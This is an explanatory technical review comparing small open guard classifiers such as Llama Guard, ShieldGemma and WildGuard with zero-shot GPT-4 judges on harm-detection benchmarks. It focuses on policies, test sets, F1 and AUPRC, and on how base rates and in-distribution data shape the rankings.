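# Zero-shot frontier models and small guard classifiers compared on harm benchmarks

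## The classifiers, the benchmarks and the scores

Companies that run chatbots often put a filter between the user and the model to catch hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, requests for help with a crime and similar material. One common approach is to instruct a leading general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, to sort text into safe and unsafe. This is called a zero-shot frontier judge, "zero-shot" because the model gets no training or worked examples for the task. The other common approach is to use a guard model, a small language model trained almost entirely for this task, usually with 1 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

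Anybody can download a small open guard and run it unchanged for years, whereas the owner of a frontier model charges for access and may change the model. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives both cost and changeability as reasons to build a guard. It is not obvious whether guards are less accurate than frontier models. Researchers have compared the two since late 2023, and their rankings differ, partly because they measured different things on different data.

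One such difference is between prompt harm, which concerns what the user asked, and response harm, which concerns what the model answered. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, believed they were the first to treat these as separate tasks. In their example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is harmless, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning. Conversely, when an assistant refuses a harmful request, the prompt is unsafe but the response is fine.

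Both tasks also depend on a policy, the written list and description of harm categories that a classifier applies. Policies differ in which categories they include and in what counts as unsafe within each category. Llama Guard's policy, for example, treats any reply to a suicidal user as unsafe unless it links to health resources, even if the reply is entirely supportive. A classifier could correctly label the same reply safe under a different policy.

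### How each classifier reaches a verdict

Llama Guard is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 prompt-response pairs, which Meta's in-house red team had labelled under six harm categories. Its input contains the policy, an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories.

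A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate token. Each of Llama Guard's two verdict words is a single token, so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" works as a score between 0 and 1. An operator can choose the score above which to block.

Since the policy is part of the input, the operator can also swap it for another. To prepare the model for this, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to classify by the categories listed in the input.

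Google's ShieldGemma team (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, took one harm at a time. Their guard builds on Google's open model Gemma 2 and comes in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The input holds the text and a single policy, for instance the one against hate speech, and asks whether the text violates it. The answer has to start with Yes or No, and the score is

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

where P is the probability of each word as the first token. (The full formula has two more constants, for temperature and smoothing, which the team set to neutral values in its tests.) To get one overall verdict they asked about each harm and kept the highest probability. Adding a policy can only raise that maximum, so a longer list of harms can bring more catches but also more false alarms.

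WildGuard does not take a policy as input. Rao and colleagues trained it from Mistral-7B, an open model from the company Mistral, on 86,759 examples spanning 13 risk categories, and it judges harm by what it learned in that training. Given a prompt and a response, it labels whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. It gives no probabilities with these labels, which the ShieldGemma team counted as a limitation because an operator cannot make the filter stricter or looser. The weights are public, so somebody could presumably get a probability from the yes-or-no token, but Rao and colleagues used only the labels.

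A frontier judge gets only written instructions, so its verdicts depend heavily on how those are worded. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4 three short questions. The first is whether the request should be "answered according to reasonable AI assistant policies". It names no category of harm, so GPT-4 has to rely on whatever notion of a reasonable policy it picked up in training. They also tried adding guidelines and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but the short version did best overall across their evaluations. If they chose it by its results on the test sets, as their description suggests, the choice gives GPT-4 a slight advantage. The ShieldGemma team instead used its own policy questions to prompt GPT-4.

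A frontier model used as a judge can produce a score only if its owner exposes the data needed to compute one, such as token probabilities. Inan and colleagues took only labels from GPT-4, while the ShieldGemma team obtained the log probability of its first token through OpenAI's interface and converted it into a probability of violation. The two 2024 papers also used different releases of GPT-4, gpt-4-0125-preview in WildGuard and gpt-4-0613 in ShieldGemma. "GPT-4" in a results table therefore refers to one release with one instruction, and may refer to a different release or instruction in another table.

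### The test sets

The comparisons often use the same four benchmarks, which differ a good deal in where their text comes from and in their base rate (the share of items labeled unsafe).

| Benchmark | What the classifier judges | Items | Unsafe | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, test half | prompts | 5,083 | 7% | real users of a chatbot demo |
| OpenAI Moderation | single texts | 1,680 | 31% | web pages and model output |
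| BeaverTails 330k, test part | question-answer pairs | 11,088 | 55% | red-team questions, answers from a small model |
| WildGuardTest, prompt harm | prompts | about 1,700 | about 45% | synthetic |
| WildGuardTest, response harm | responses | about 1,700 | 17% | synthetic |

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the closest of these benchmarks to everyday use. Its 10,166 prompts are sampled from the opening messages that people sent to the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Of these prompts, 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model out of its rules. A random half forms the test set. To save labour, the researchers let Perspective API, a toxicity filter from Google's unit Jigsaw, mark the most innocuous prompts as safe, and labelled the rest themselves. In a trial, this shortcut missed one of 48 toxic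 prompts.

Lin and colleagues compute their scores only on the human-labelled part of the ToxicChat test set. Rao and colleagues also use a human-labelled subset, which has 2,853 prompts, of which 362 (12.7%) are harmful. ToxicChat scores from two papers can therefore come from different test sets.

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published the OpenAI Moderation set with *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They could not release OpenAI's real traffic for privacy reasons, so they released 1,680 texts taken from model output and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with labels for eight categories such as sexual content, hate and self-harm. Many of these texts do not look like requests to a chatbot, but Inan and colleagues and Rao and colleagues score them as prompts. The ShieldGemma team thought the style matched neither a prompt nor a response,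 and entered each text as model output with an empty prompt.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether responses are harmful. It uses questions that red-teamers wrote to provoke a chatbot, each answered several times by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The larger release holds 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, 99,734 of them unique, and 55.36% are labelled unsafe, compared with 57.32% in the earlier 30,000-pair release. Crowdworkers judged each pair as a whole against 14 harm categories, rather than judging whether the answer's wording was toxic, and agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time. A pair is safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 categories, so a harmful question can be part of a safe pair if the answer is good.

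WildGuardTest is the test half of the WildGuard project. Rao and colleagues generated both the prompts and the responses with language models, and three annotators labelled every pair. Nearly half of the prompts, 796 of about 1,700, are adversarial. An adversarial prompt is one that somebody has reworded to disguise its intent, or a harmless prompt in the same style. To write them, the team collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations and had a model combine two to seven of them per prompt. The harmless ones matter here, because without them a classifier could do well by flagging anything that smells of role-play. (The paper gives slightly different item counts in different places, from 1,699 to 1,777.)

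*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 35 existing datasets, including ToxicChat, the OpenAI set and BeaverTails, with five new ones. Four of the new datasets are translations of English prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Bassani and Sanchez reduced every label to safe or unsafe because no common list of harm categories exists, and they left out jailbreak text. According to their table, 19 of the 40 datasets contain only unsafe items, so false alarms are impossible on those sets and a program that labels everything "unsafe" gets full marks.

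### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

A classifier with two possible verdicts can be right or wrong in two ways each. Write TP for the unsafe items it flags, FN for the unsafe items it misses, FP for the safe items it flags by mistake and TN for the safe items it lets through. Then:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that really are unsafe.
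- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe items that it flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 through recall alone. In terms of counts, F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The formula omits true negatives (TN), the safe items that the classifier correctly lets through. Papers usually report F1 multiplied by 100.

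All of these hold at one threshold. A classifier that produces a score has a different precision and recall at every threshold, and plotting precision against recall for all of them gives the precision-recall curve. AUPRC is the area under that curve. In practice one ranks the items by score, moves the threshold down the list, and adds up

AUPRC = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

where Rₖ and Pₖ are recall and precision at the k-th threshold. A bare label gives a single point and no curve, which is why WildGuard has no AUPRC in the published tables and GPT-4 often has none.

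Researchers disagree about whether to prefer AUPRC or F1. Inan and colleagues made AUPRC their main measure because it shows the whole trade-off between precision and recall. Bassani and Sanchez rejected it, arguing that it overweights precision and hides poor recall. They used F1 instead, and recall for datasets with only unsafe examples. The ShieldGemma team reported both AUPRC and an "optimal F1", the F1 at the best threshold. Comparing that figure with the F1 of a model such as WildGuard favours ShieldGemma, because WildGuard has no threshold to optimise.

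### What the base rate does to a score

Recall and the false-alarm rate are shares within the unsafe and the safe items respectively, so the mix of the two in a test set does not touch them. Precision does depend on the mix, and F1 and AUPRC inherit the dependence. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, wrote the relation out. With R for recall, F for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, it comes to

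precision = R / (R + F × (1 − b)/b)

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F × (1 − b)/b)

A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would get a higher F1 on BeaverTails than on ToxicChat, because a larger share of BeaverTails is unsafe. At ToxicChat's base rate, 10,000 prompts include 700 unsafe ones, of which the classifier catches 630, and 9,300 safe ones, of which it flags 465. Its precision is 630/1,095, or 58%, and its F1 is 70%. At BeaverTails' base rate, 10,000 pairs include 5,500 unsafe ones, of which it catches 4,950, and 4,500 safe ones, of which it flags 225. Its precision rises to 96% and its F1 to 93%. The table below repeats the calculation for other base rates and adds a useless classifier that flags everything.

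| Base rate | Where it occurs | Precision | F1 | F1 if it flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | random sample of OpenAI traffic | 39 | 54 | 7 |
| 7% | ToxicChat, full test half | 58 | 70 | 13 |
| 17% | WildGuardTest, responses | 79 | 84 | 29 |
| 31% | OpenAI Moderation | 89 | 89 | 47 |
| 45% | WildGuardTest, prompts | 94 | 92 | 62 |
| 55% | BeaverTails | 96 | 93 | 71 |
| 100% | 19 of the GuardBench sets | 100 | 95 | 100 |

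A classifier with an F1 of 70 on ToxicChat may therefore be better than one with an F1 of 85 on BeaverTails, where flagging everything scores 71. The same effect appears within one benchmark, as the two WildGuardTest rows differ by eight points for the same classifier. The top row comes from Markov and colleagues, who found undesired content in only 3.4% of randomly sampled production traffic. At that rate, most of this classifier's flags would be wrong.

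The base rate can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival classifier flags less often, catching 75% of unsafe items and wrongly flagging 1% of safe ones. Its F1 is higher than the first classifier's when 7% of items are unsafe (80 against 70), but lower when 55% are (85 against 93). Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, showed that such reversals also occur with AUPRC. Although AUPRC covers all thresholds, it still depends on the base rate because the whole precision-recall curve shifts with it. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives that the curve always ends at a precision equal to the base rate, where the classifier flags everything. Random scores would get an AUPRC of about 0.07 on ToxicChat and 0.55 on BeaverTails.

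*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposed correcting for differences in base rate by recomputing precision as if every test set had the same reference base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, uses a "calibrated F1" of this kind. The correction requires recall and the false-alarm rate. Readers can calculate the false-alarm rate from precision, recall and the base rate, but not from F1 alone, and many guard papers report only F1.

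Even with corrected numbers, benchmarks would not be interchangeable, because their items differ. The two versions of ToxicChat show how much that can matter. The 362 harmful prompts in the smaller version are also about 7.1% of 5,083, so it seems to keep all the unsafe prompts and drop about 2,230 safe ones. By the formula, this change should raise the example classifier's F1 from 70 to 80, but that assumes the missing safe prompts were as likely to cause a false alarm as the rest. If they are the ones that Perspective API rated innocuous, hardly any classifier would flag them, and F1 ignores safe items that nobody flags. The real gain is probably small, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues expected when they left the automatically labelled prompts out of their scores.

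### In-distribution and off-distribution tests

A test is in-distribution for a classifier if its items come from the same source or pipeline as the training data, and off-distribution if they differ in source, style, type of harm or policy. Scores can be much lower off-distribution. Lin and colleagues trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on various toxicity datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxicChat's own training half reached an F1 of 72.1. The best of the others reached 51.6, and a version trained on all six outside datasets together reached 42.7.

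Most guards have been tested on data from the same distribution as their training data, usually in the paper that introduces them. Llama Guard's own test set is the quarter of its labelled data that was not used for training. ShieldGemma's has 4,500 examples from the pipeline that also produced its 10,500 training examples, and WildGuardTest came from the same generation process as WildGuard's synthetic training data. Public benchmarks can also overlap with a guard's training data. MD-Judge, another guard built on Mistral-7B, had both BeaverTails and ToxicChat in its training data, and Bassani and Sanchez mark its scores on those benchmarks with an asterisk.

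Some guards' training data partly overlaps with BeaverTails, which is easy to miss. Llama Guard's training prompts come from a collection of red-team conversations that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Most of the BeaverTails questions come from the same collection, as does a small part of WildGuard's training data. The answers and policy in BeaverTails are therefore new to these guards, but its questions are much less so.

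A frontier judge has no home test set in this sense, since as far as outsiders know, nobody trained GPT-4 to label any of these benchmarks. But the benchmarks are public, and some of their text may well have been in frontier models' training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

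## Guard developers' tests on their own data

The first published comparison of a guard with a frontier judge is in the appendix of the Llama Guard paper, from December 2023. Inan and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 out of their main tables because those use AUPRC, which requires scores, and they had only labels from GPT-4. In the appendix, they set Llama Guard's threshold at 0.5 and compared the two models' labels on their own test set of about 3,500 pairs.

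| Task | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Unsafe items missed | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | about 230 | about 200 (11%) |
| Prompts | GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | about 90 | about 630 (35%) |
| Responses | Llama Guard | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.884 | about 250 | about 180 (11%) |
| Responses | GPT-4 | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.801 | about 390 | about 340 (21%) |

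(The last two columns follow from the published figures if the test quarter has the same mix of safe and unsafe items as the whole, which is close to half and half.)

On responses, Llama Guard was better in both respects. GPT-4 missed far fewer unsafe prompts than Llama Guard, but it also flagged more of the safe ones, over a third. Llama Guard could catch more unsafe prompts at a lower threshold, but the paper doesn't give its precision at GPT-4's recall, so it is unclear how far ahead Llama Guard would be at the same recall.

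Because the test set is balanced, GPT-4's false alarms lower its F1 less than they would if harmful prompts were rare. If both models' error rates stayed the same at ToxicChat's 7% base rate, Llama Guard's F1 would be about 0.52 and GPT-4's about 0.29. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the test prompts come from red-team conversations, and the safe ones are likely to be harder to classify than everyday requests.

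Some of the 630 flagged prompts may also be harmful in ways that Meta's policy did not list. Privacy, for example, was not among its six categories. Inan and colleagues say only that they prompted GPT-4 zero-shot in a similar way to Llama Guard, so it is hard to judge how closely GPT-4 was limited to those six categories.

### GPT-4's scores on single categories

The appendix also breaks the results down by category, where GPT-4 appears to do very poorly. Its F1 for self-harm prompts is 0.075, although it caught all of them.

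| Category | Unsafe prompts in the test | GPT-4 recall | GPT-4 precision | False alarms this implies | GPT-4 F1 | Llama Guard F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | about 980 | 0.983 | 0.595 | 650 | 0.741 | 0.847 |
| Violence and hate | about 440 | 0.865 | 0.379 | 620 | 0.527 | 0.754 |
| Controlled substances | about 133 | 1.000 | 0.176 | 620 | 0.300 | 0.836 |
| Sexual content | about 68 | 0.941 | 0.093 | 620 | 0.170 | 0.714 |
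| Guns and illegal weapons | about 35 | 0.971 | 0.052 | 620 | 0.099 | 0.742 |
| Self-harm | about 25 | 1.000 | 0.039 | 620 | 0.075 | 0.852 |

The implied false alarms are nearly the same in every category, and they roughly equal the 630 safe prompts that GPT-4 flagged overall. This doesn't fit the explanation that GPT-4, when asked about self-harm, also flagged violence, drugs and every other harm, and that the scoring counted those flags as errors. If those flags had counted, self-harm would have had over 2,000 false alarms and a precision of about 1%.

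Inan and colleagues seem to have taken a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from GPT-4 for each prompt and reused it for all six categories. They describe such a method, "1-vs-benign", for the commercial moderation services in their tests. It drops prompts from the other harm categories and compares each category with the safe prompts alone. The same false alarms, about 620 of them, then count against every category, and they far outnumber the items in a category that has only 25.

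Llama Guard's category scores come from a different procedure. Its input listed only the category being tested, and prompts with other harms counted as safe. Keeping those prompts in made the test harder in one way, but the guard could tailor its answer to the category. If its 200 overall false alarms had been counted against self-harm, as GPT-4's were, its F1 there would have been about 0.2 at most. The two columns of category scores are therefore not comparable, and GPT-4's 0.075 is very weak evidence of how well it recognises self-harm.

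### The Llama Guard 2 and 3 model cards

Meta repeated the comparison for each new version in its model card, a short technical description published with the model. *Meta Llama Guard 2* (Llama Team, 2024) moved to a policy of 11 categories based on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the card for the next version, covers all 13 hazards on that list and adds a category for abuse of code tools. Both cards include results for GPT-4 and give false-alarm rates, which they call false positive rates. The table shows the results for English responses, with the false-alarm rate in brackets.

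| Test set | Harm categories | New guard, F1 | Previous guard, F1 | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, December 2023 | 6 | 0.884 (11%) | none | 0.801 (21%) |
| Llama Guard 2, April 2024 | 11 | 0.915 (4.0%) | 0.665 (2.7%) | 0.796 (15.1%) |
| Llama Guard 3, July 2024 | 13 | 0.939 (4.0%) | 0.877 (8.1%) | 0.805 (15.2%) |

The newest guard scores best in each test. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe responses than GPT-4 and also flagged fewer safe ones, so its lead does not come from caution alone. Its model card gives a recall of 0.931 on these responses. Its precision and false-alarm rate imply that about 43% of the responses are unsafe, which puts GPT-4's recall at about 0.81.

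The most informative column is the one for the first Llama Guard, which had beaten GPT-4 by eight points under its own six categories. Under eleven categories its F1 fell to 0.665, thirteen points behind GPT-4, whose score hardly changed. The Llama Team attributed the fall to the larger policy, which the old guard had never been trained on. Its false-alarm rate stayed very low, so its errors were mostly missed harmful content, and its AUPRC of 0.854 suggests that a lower threshold would have recovered part of the loss. The ranking of this guard and GPT-4 had still reversed within four months on the same company's data, most likely because Meta had changed what it counted as harm.

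The Llama Guard 2 card also has results on three public datasets, labelled under other people's policies. GPT-4 has a higher F1 and a higher false-alarm rate than Llama Guard 2 on all three.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 2, F1 | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest (a test for excessive refusals) | 0.884 (8.4%) | 0.895 (12.8%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.807 (6.0%) | 0.842 (9.2%) |
| BeaverTails-30k | 0.736 (5.9%) | 0.802 (25.6%) |

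The Llama Team argued that its guard had the better trade-off on the first two datasets, and that GPT-4's false-alarm rates could make it impractical to use. The argument is reasonable for a busy chatbot, where nearly all traffic is harmless. It is less convincing for BeaverTails, where Llama Guard 2 missed a lot of the content labeled unsafe because the dataset has a lower threshold for "unsafe" than Meta does.

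The team then trained Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails' own training data. It had to build its own split of BeaverTails because the standard test set overlapped with Llama Guard 2's training data. F1 rose from 0.736 to 0.852, which moved the guard from well behind GPT-4 to five points ahead, but its false-alarm rate also rose, to 10.1%. So with enough labelled examples, a guard can gain the same advantage on someone else's policy that it has on its own developer's.

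Even on a developer's own data, an average score can hide categories where a guard model does poorly. In Meta's test, Llama Guard 2 missed 4% of the violent-crime responses but 28% of the self-harm responses and 27% of those involving child exploitation. The model card doesn't give GPT-4's results by category.

In the Llama Guard 3 card, Meta extended the comparison to seven other languages, from French to Thai. The guard's F1 was 12 to 19 points above GPT-4's in each, and it had false-alarm rates of 2% to 6%, compared with 12% to 21% for GPT-4. On abuse of a code interpreter, GPT-4 flagged 90% of the safe items and had an F1 of 0.636, compared with 0.885 for Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 2, which had no training for this category, also did poorly, flagging 67% of the safe items with an F1 of 0.683. Meta had deliberately collected safe training examples that were close to what it would call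 unsafe. If the test items resemble them, a classifier would need such examples to learn where Meta draws the line, and neither GPT-4 nor Llama Guard 2 had seen any.

A much smaller guard did nearly as well on this test. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, shrank a 1-billion-parameter version to 440 megabytes by removing layers, storing the weights at lower precision and training the result to imitate a larger Llama Guard. It runs on an ordinary phone. On Meta's English test it reached an F1 of 0.904 with a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, compared with the same 0.805 and 15.2% for GPT-4. It also had a higher F1 than GPT-4 in all eight other languages tested, though it raised slightly more false alarms in German. A model this small is unlikely to understand language better than GPT-4, so its advantage presumably comes mainly from having learned how Meta labels content.

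### ShieldGemma's own test sets

*ShieldGemma* (July 2024) tested GPT-4 under more favorable conditions than Meta had. It gave GPT-4 the guard's own policy questions and scored each model at its best threshold. A tendency to flag too much lowers GPT-4's score less in such a comparison, because the threshold can correct for it.

| Classifier | Prompts, optimal F1 | Prompts, AUPRC | Responses, optimal F1 | Responses, AUPRC |
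|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.802 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.828 | 0.894 | 0.753 | 0.817 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.830 | 0.883 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| GPT-4 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

The 9B guard leads GPT-4 by 1.8 points of F1 on prompts and 4.0 on responses. Llama Guard's leads in 2023 were about three times as large on prompts and twice as large on responses. The gap is probably smaller here partly because GPT-4 was treated better, though the data also differ. The test has only about 900 unsafe prompts, so the 1.8-point lead could be partly due to chance. The leads in AUPRC are wider, at 4.7 and 6.8 points. The 9B guard's average lead is larger on two public benchmarks, but there the team took the competing models' scores from other papers. As with Llama Guard, size made little difference on the developers' own data, where the 2B guard came within 1.5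 points of the 27B one.

These test sets are deliberately harder than Meta's. The team started with about 134,000 texts, mostly written by Google's Gemini models, and had an older Gemma model estimate how likely each was to violate the policy. The team then kept mainly the texts the model was unsure about, plus a small share of confident cases, and discarded near-duplicates. Three people labelled each remaining text, and the majority label was used. The training and test examples both came from this process, so they share topics, style and the raters' reading of the policy.

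The ShieldGemma team acknowledged the consequence. It called the gap to GPT-4 expected and the comparison less favourable to GPT-4, because its own models had trained on data similar to the test data while GPT-4 had no specific training. It wrote this about the results for single harm types, where GPT-4 fell much further behind, but it applies just as well to the overall scores. (Meta's cards likewise warn that a model should do better on a test that follows its own policy.)

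The explanation that fails for Llama Guard's appendix does hold for ShieldGemma's results on single harm types. The ShieldGemma team asked GPT-4 about each harm separately and counted all other harms as safe. GPT-4 also labelled 76% of the hate speech as harassment, and most of those labels will have counted against it. Whether they are mistakes is debatable, since Google defines harassment as malicious, intimidating, bullying or abusive content aimed at another individual, and much hate speech seems to fit. But only 141 of the 4,500 test items carry more than one harm label, so the raters must usually have picked one. A guard trained on their labels learns to do the same, whereas GPT-4 had only the definitions.

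Comparing a guard with a zero-shot frontier model on the guard developer's own data is the right test for a company that wants to enforce a fixed policy and can label ten thousand examples of it. The test measures how well the guard has learned its developer's policy and how far the judgments of a model not trained on that policy depart from it. A company with a different policy can't use the results to choose a classifier. The results also can't show which of the two is better at recognising harm in general, because the labels that define a right answer come from the process that trained the guard.

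### One platform's policy and a mixed test set

Developers still test guards on their own data, and a case from December 2025 shows how large an advantage this can give them. The games platform Roblox forbids 25 categories of content, including some that few other companies would call harmful, such as profanity, political figures and attempts to direct users off the platform. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter guard trained for this policy and tested on 2,872 prompt-response pairs labelled by Roblox's policy experts.

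| Classifier | F1 on Roblox's test |
|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4o | 0.663 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.555 |
| Four other guards | 0.035 to 0.259 |
| Roblox Guard trained only on public data | 0.203 |

The last row shows the same model trained with the same procedure but without about 174,000 synthetic examples, which the team had produced by giving a language model the policy document and asking for prompts that might violate it. Without them, the guard lost three quarters of its score and fell far behind GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4. GPT-4o did better than every guard that had not been trained on this policy. Some of those guards could not be expected to do well; WildGuard, for example, takes no policy as input.

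GPT-4o's score needs careful interpretation. When choosing models to label their training data, Nandwana and colleagues measured GPT-4o against human experts on a separate set and got an F1 of 0.856, with 90% recall and a 9% false-alarm rate. Either that set was easier or GPT-4o had a better instruction there, and the paper doesn't establish which.

A guard does not always beat a frontier model on its own developers' test. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard, GuardAdvisor, on more than 50 public datasets and tested it on 8,774 prompts from a similar mixture, partly from the same sources. They gave GPT-4o a matching instruction and counted a verdict as correct only if the accompanying explanation was consistent. GPT-4o averaged 91.4% accuracy over harmful and harmless items, and GuardAdvisor 90.5%. GPT-4o caught slightly more of the harmful prompts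 (87.4% against 86.0%), and the two were level on the harmless ones. The scores were probably close because the harmful prompts came from many datasets, each labelled under its own rules, so GuardAdvisor had no single policy to learn.

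## WildGuard's comparison with GPT-4 on public benchmarks

Data that other people collected and labelled test a guard more fairly than its developer's own data. In June 2024 Rao and colleagues ran WildGuard, GPT-4, OpenAI's moderation service and ten older open models on several public benchmarks and on their own WildGuardTest. Later testers have reused the scores and the benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranks guards by their average F1 on WildGuardTest prompts, ToxicChat and XSTest.

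Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the table's rows for GPT-4 and OpenAI's moderation model. The GPT-4 row used the release gpt-4-0125-preview, prompted with the three short questions that did best among several instructions. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of retired models, dates that release's shutdown to 26 March 2026. It also lists the company's older text-moderation models, which must include the one in this comparison, as closed since October 2025. By then OpenAI had a more accurate successor, announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

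NVIDIA made Aegis-Guard, another classifier in the comparison, by training Llama Guard further on about 10,800 prompts with responses. Annotators could mark ambiguous cases as "Needs Caution", which the Defensive version of the guard treats as harmful and the Permissive version treats as harmless.

The table gives F1 × 100, with each classifier's rank among the seven prompt classifiers in brackets. MD-Judge and BeaverDam judge only responses. The last row gives the score a program would get by flagging everything, calculated from the make-up of each test set.

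| Classifier | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench prompts | WildGuardTest prompts | BeaverTails responses | WildGuardTest responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 70.8 (2) | 72.1 (5) | 98.9 (2) | 88.9 (1) | 84.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 (4) | 70.5 (6) | 100 (1) | 87.9 (2) | 86.1 | 77.3 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 73.0 (1) | 74.7 (4) | 70.5 (5) | 71.5 (4) | 73.8 | 56.4 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 70.0 (3) | 67.5 (7) | 77.7 (4) | 78.5 (3) | 74.7 | 49.1 |
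| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 (6) | 76.1 (2) | 94.0 (3) | 70.9 (5) | 71.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama Guard | 61.6 (5) | 75.8 (3) | 67.2 (6) | 56.0 (6) | 67.1 | 50.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 25.4 (7) | 79.0 (1) | 9.6 (7) | 12.1 (7) | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 86.7 | 76.8 |
| BeaverDam | – | – | – | – | 89.9 | 63.4 |
| Flagging everything | 23 | 47 | 100 | 62 | 73 | 29 |

### Four benchmarks, four winners

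A different model ranks first on each of the four prompt benchmarks. GPT-4 ranks fourth on ToxicChat, sixth on OpenAI Moderation, first on HarmBench and second on WildGuardTest. Models that rank high on ToxicChat tend to rank low on OpenAI Moderation. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is −0.68. The HarmBench and WildGuardTest rankings are much more similar, with a correlation of 0.86.

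OpenAI's moderation service is the extreme case, ranking first on OpenAI's own test set and last on all the others. Markov and colleagues trained the system behind it to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and the OpenAI set is labeled for the same categories. Harmful requests to chatbots often contain no such language. When Lin and colleagues tested the service on ToxicChat in 2023, 84% of the prompts it flagged were toxic, but it flagged only 12% of the toxic prompts. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) found that the service gave scores above 0.5 to 14.9% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, compared with 71.5% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. So the same tool can look useless or quite good depending on which collection of real user prompts it is tested on.

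GPT-4's sixth place on the OpenAI set is more surprising, and is probably due more to the instruction than to the model. GPT-4 had to decide whether the user's request should be answered, but many of the texts in this set are web-page excerpts that contain no request. Two months earlier, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 2 had ranked the two models the other way round on the same benchmark, with GPT-4 at 84.2 and Llama Guard 2 at 80.7. In Rao and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored almost 14 points lower than that and Llama Guard 2 about 5 points lower. A different GPT-4 release could explain some of the difference, but a 14-point drop between two releases of a strong model seems unlikely unless the testers also asked the question differently.

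HarmBench is a collection of requests that researchers wrote to test whether attacks can make a model misbehave. Rao and colleagues took 239 of its prompts, all of them harmful. Precision is therefore always 100%, and F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), and so R = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, GPT-4 caught all 239 prompts, WildGuard caught 234, Llama Guard 2 caught 212, Llama Guard caught 121 and OpenAI's service caught 12. Some of the prompts request copyrighted text, which neither the first Llama Guard's six categories nor those of OpenAI's service cover. GPT-4's perfect score shows that it doesn't miss blatant requests, but doesn't measure how many harmless ones it would block.

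The two versions of Aegis-Guard, which differ in how they treat ambiguous cases, show how much strictness alone can affect a ranking. The strict version scores 7 points higher on HarmBench and on WildGuardTest prompts, where harmful items are common. The lenient version scores 3 points higher on ToxicChat and 7 points higher on the OpenAI set, where harmful items are rarer. Averaged over the five public prompt benchmarks in the study, both versions have an F1 of 80.0. A buyer who looked at only one of these benchmarks would probably conclude that one version was clearly better.

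### Guards trained on BeaverTails

Two guards score higher than GPT-4 on BeaverTails, and both were trained on BeaverTails data. BeaverDam, which the BeaverTails project trained only on that data, scores 89.9. MD-Judge scores 86.7. According to *SALAD-Bench* (2024), which introduced MD-Judge, the model was also trained on part of LMSYS-Chat and on generated question-answer pairs whose questions contain jailbreak attacks.

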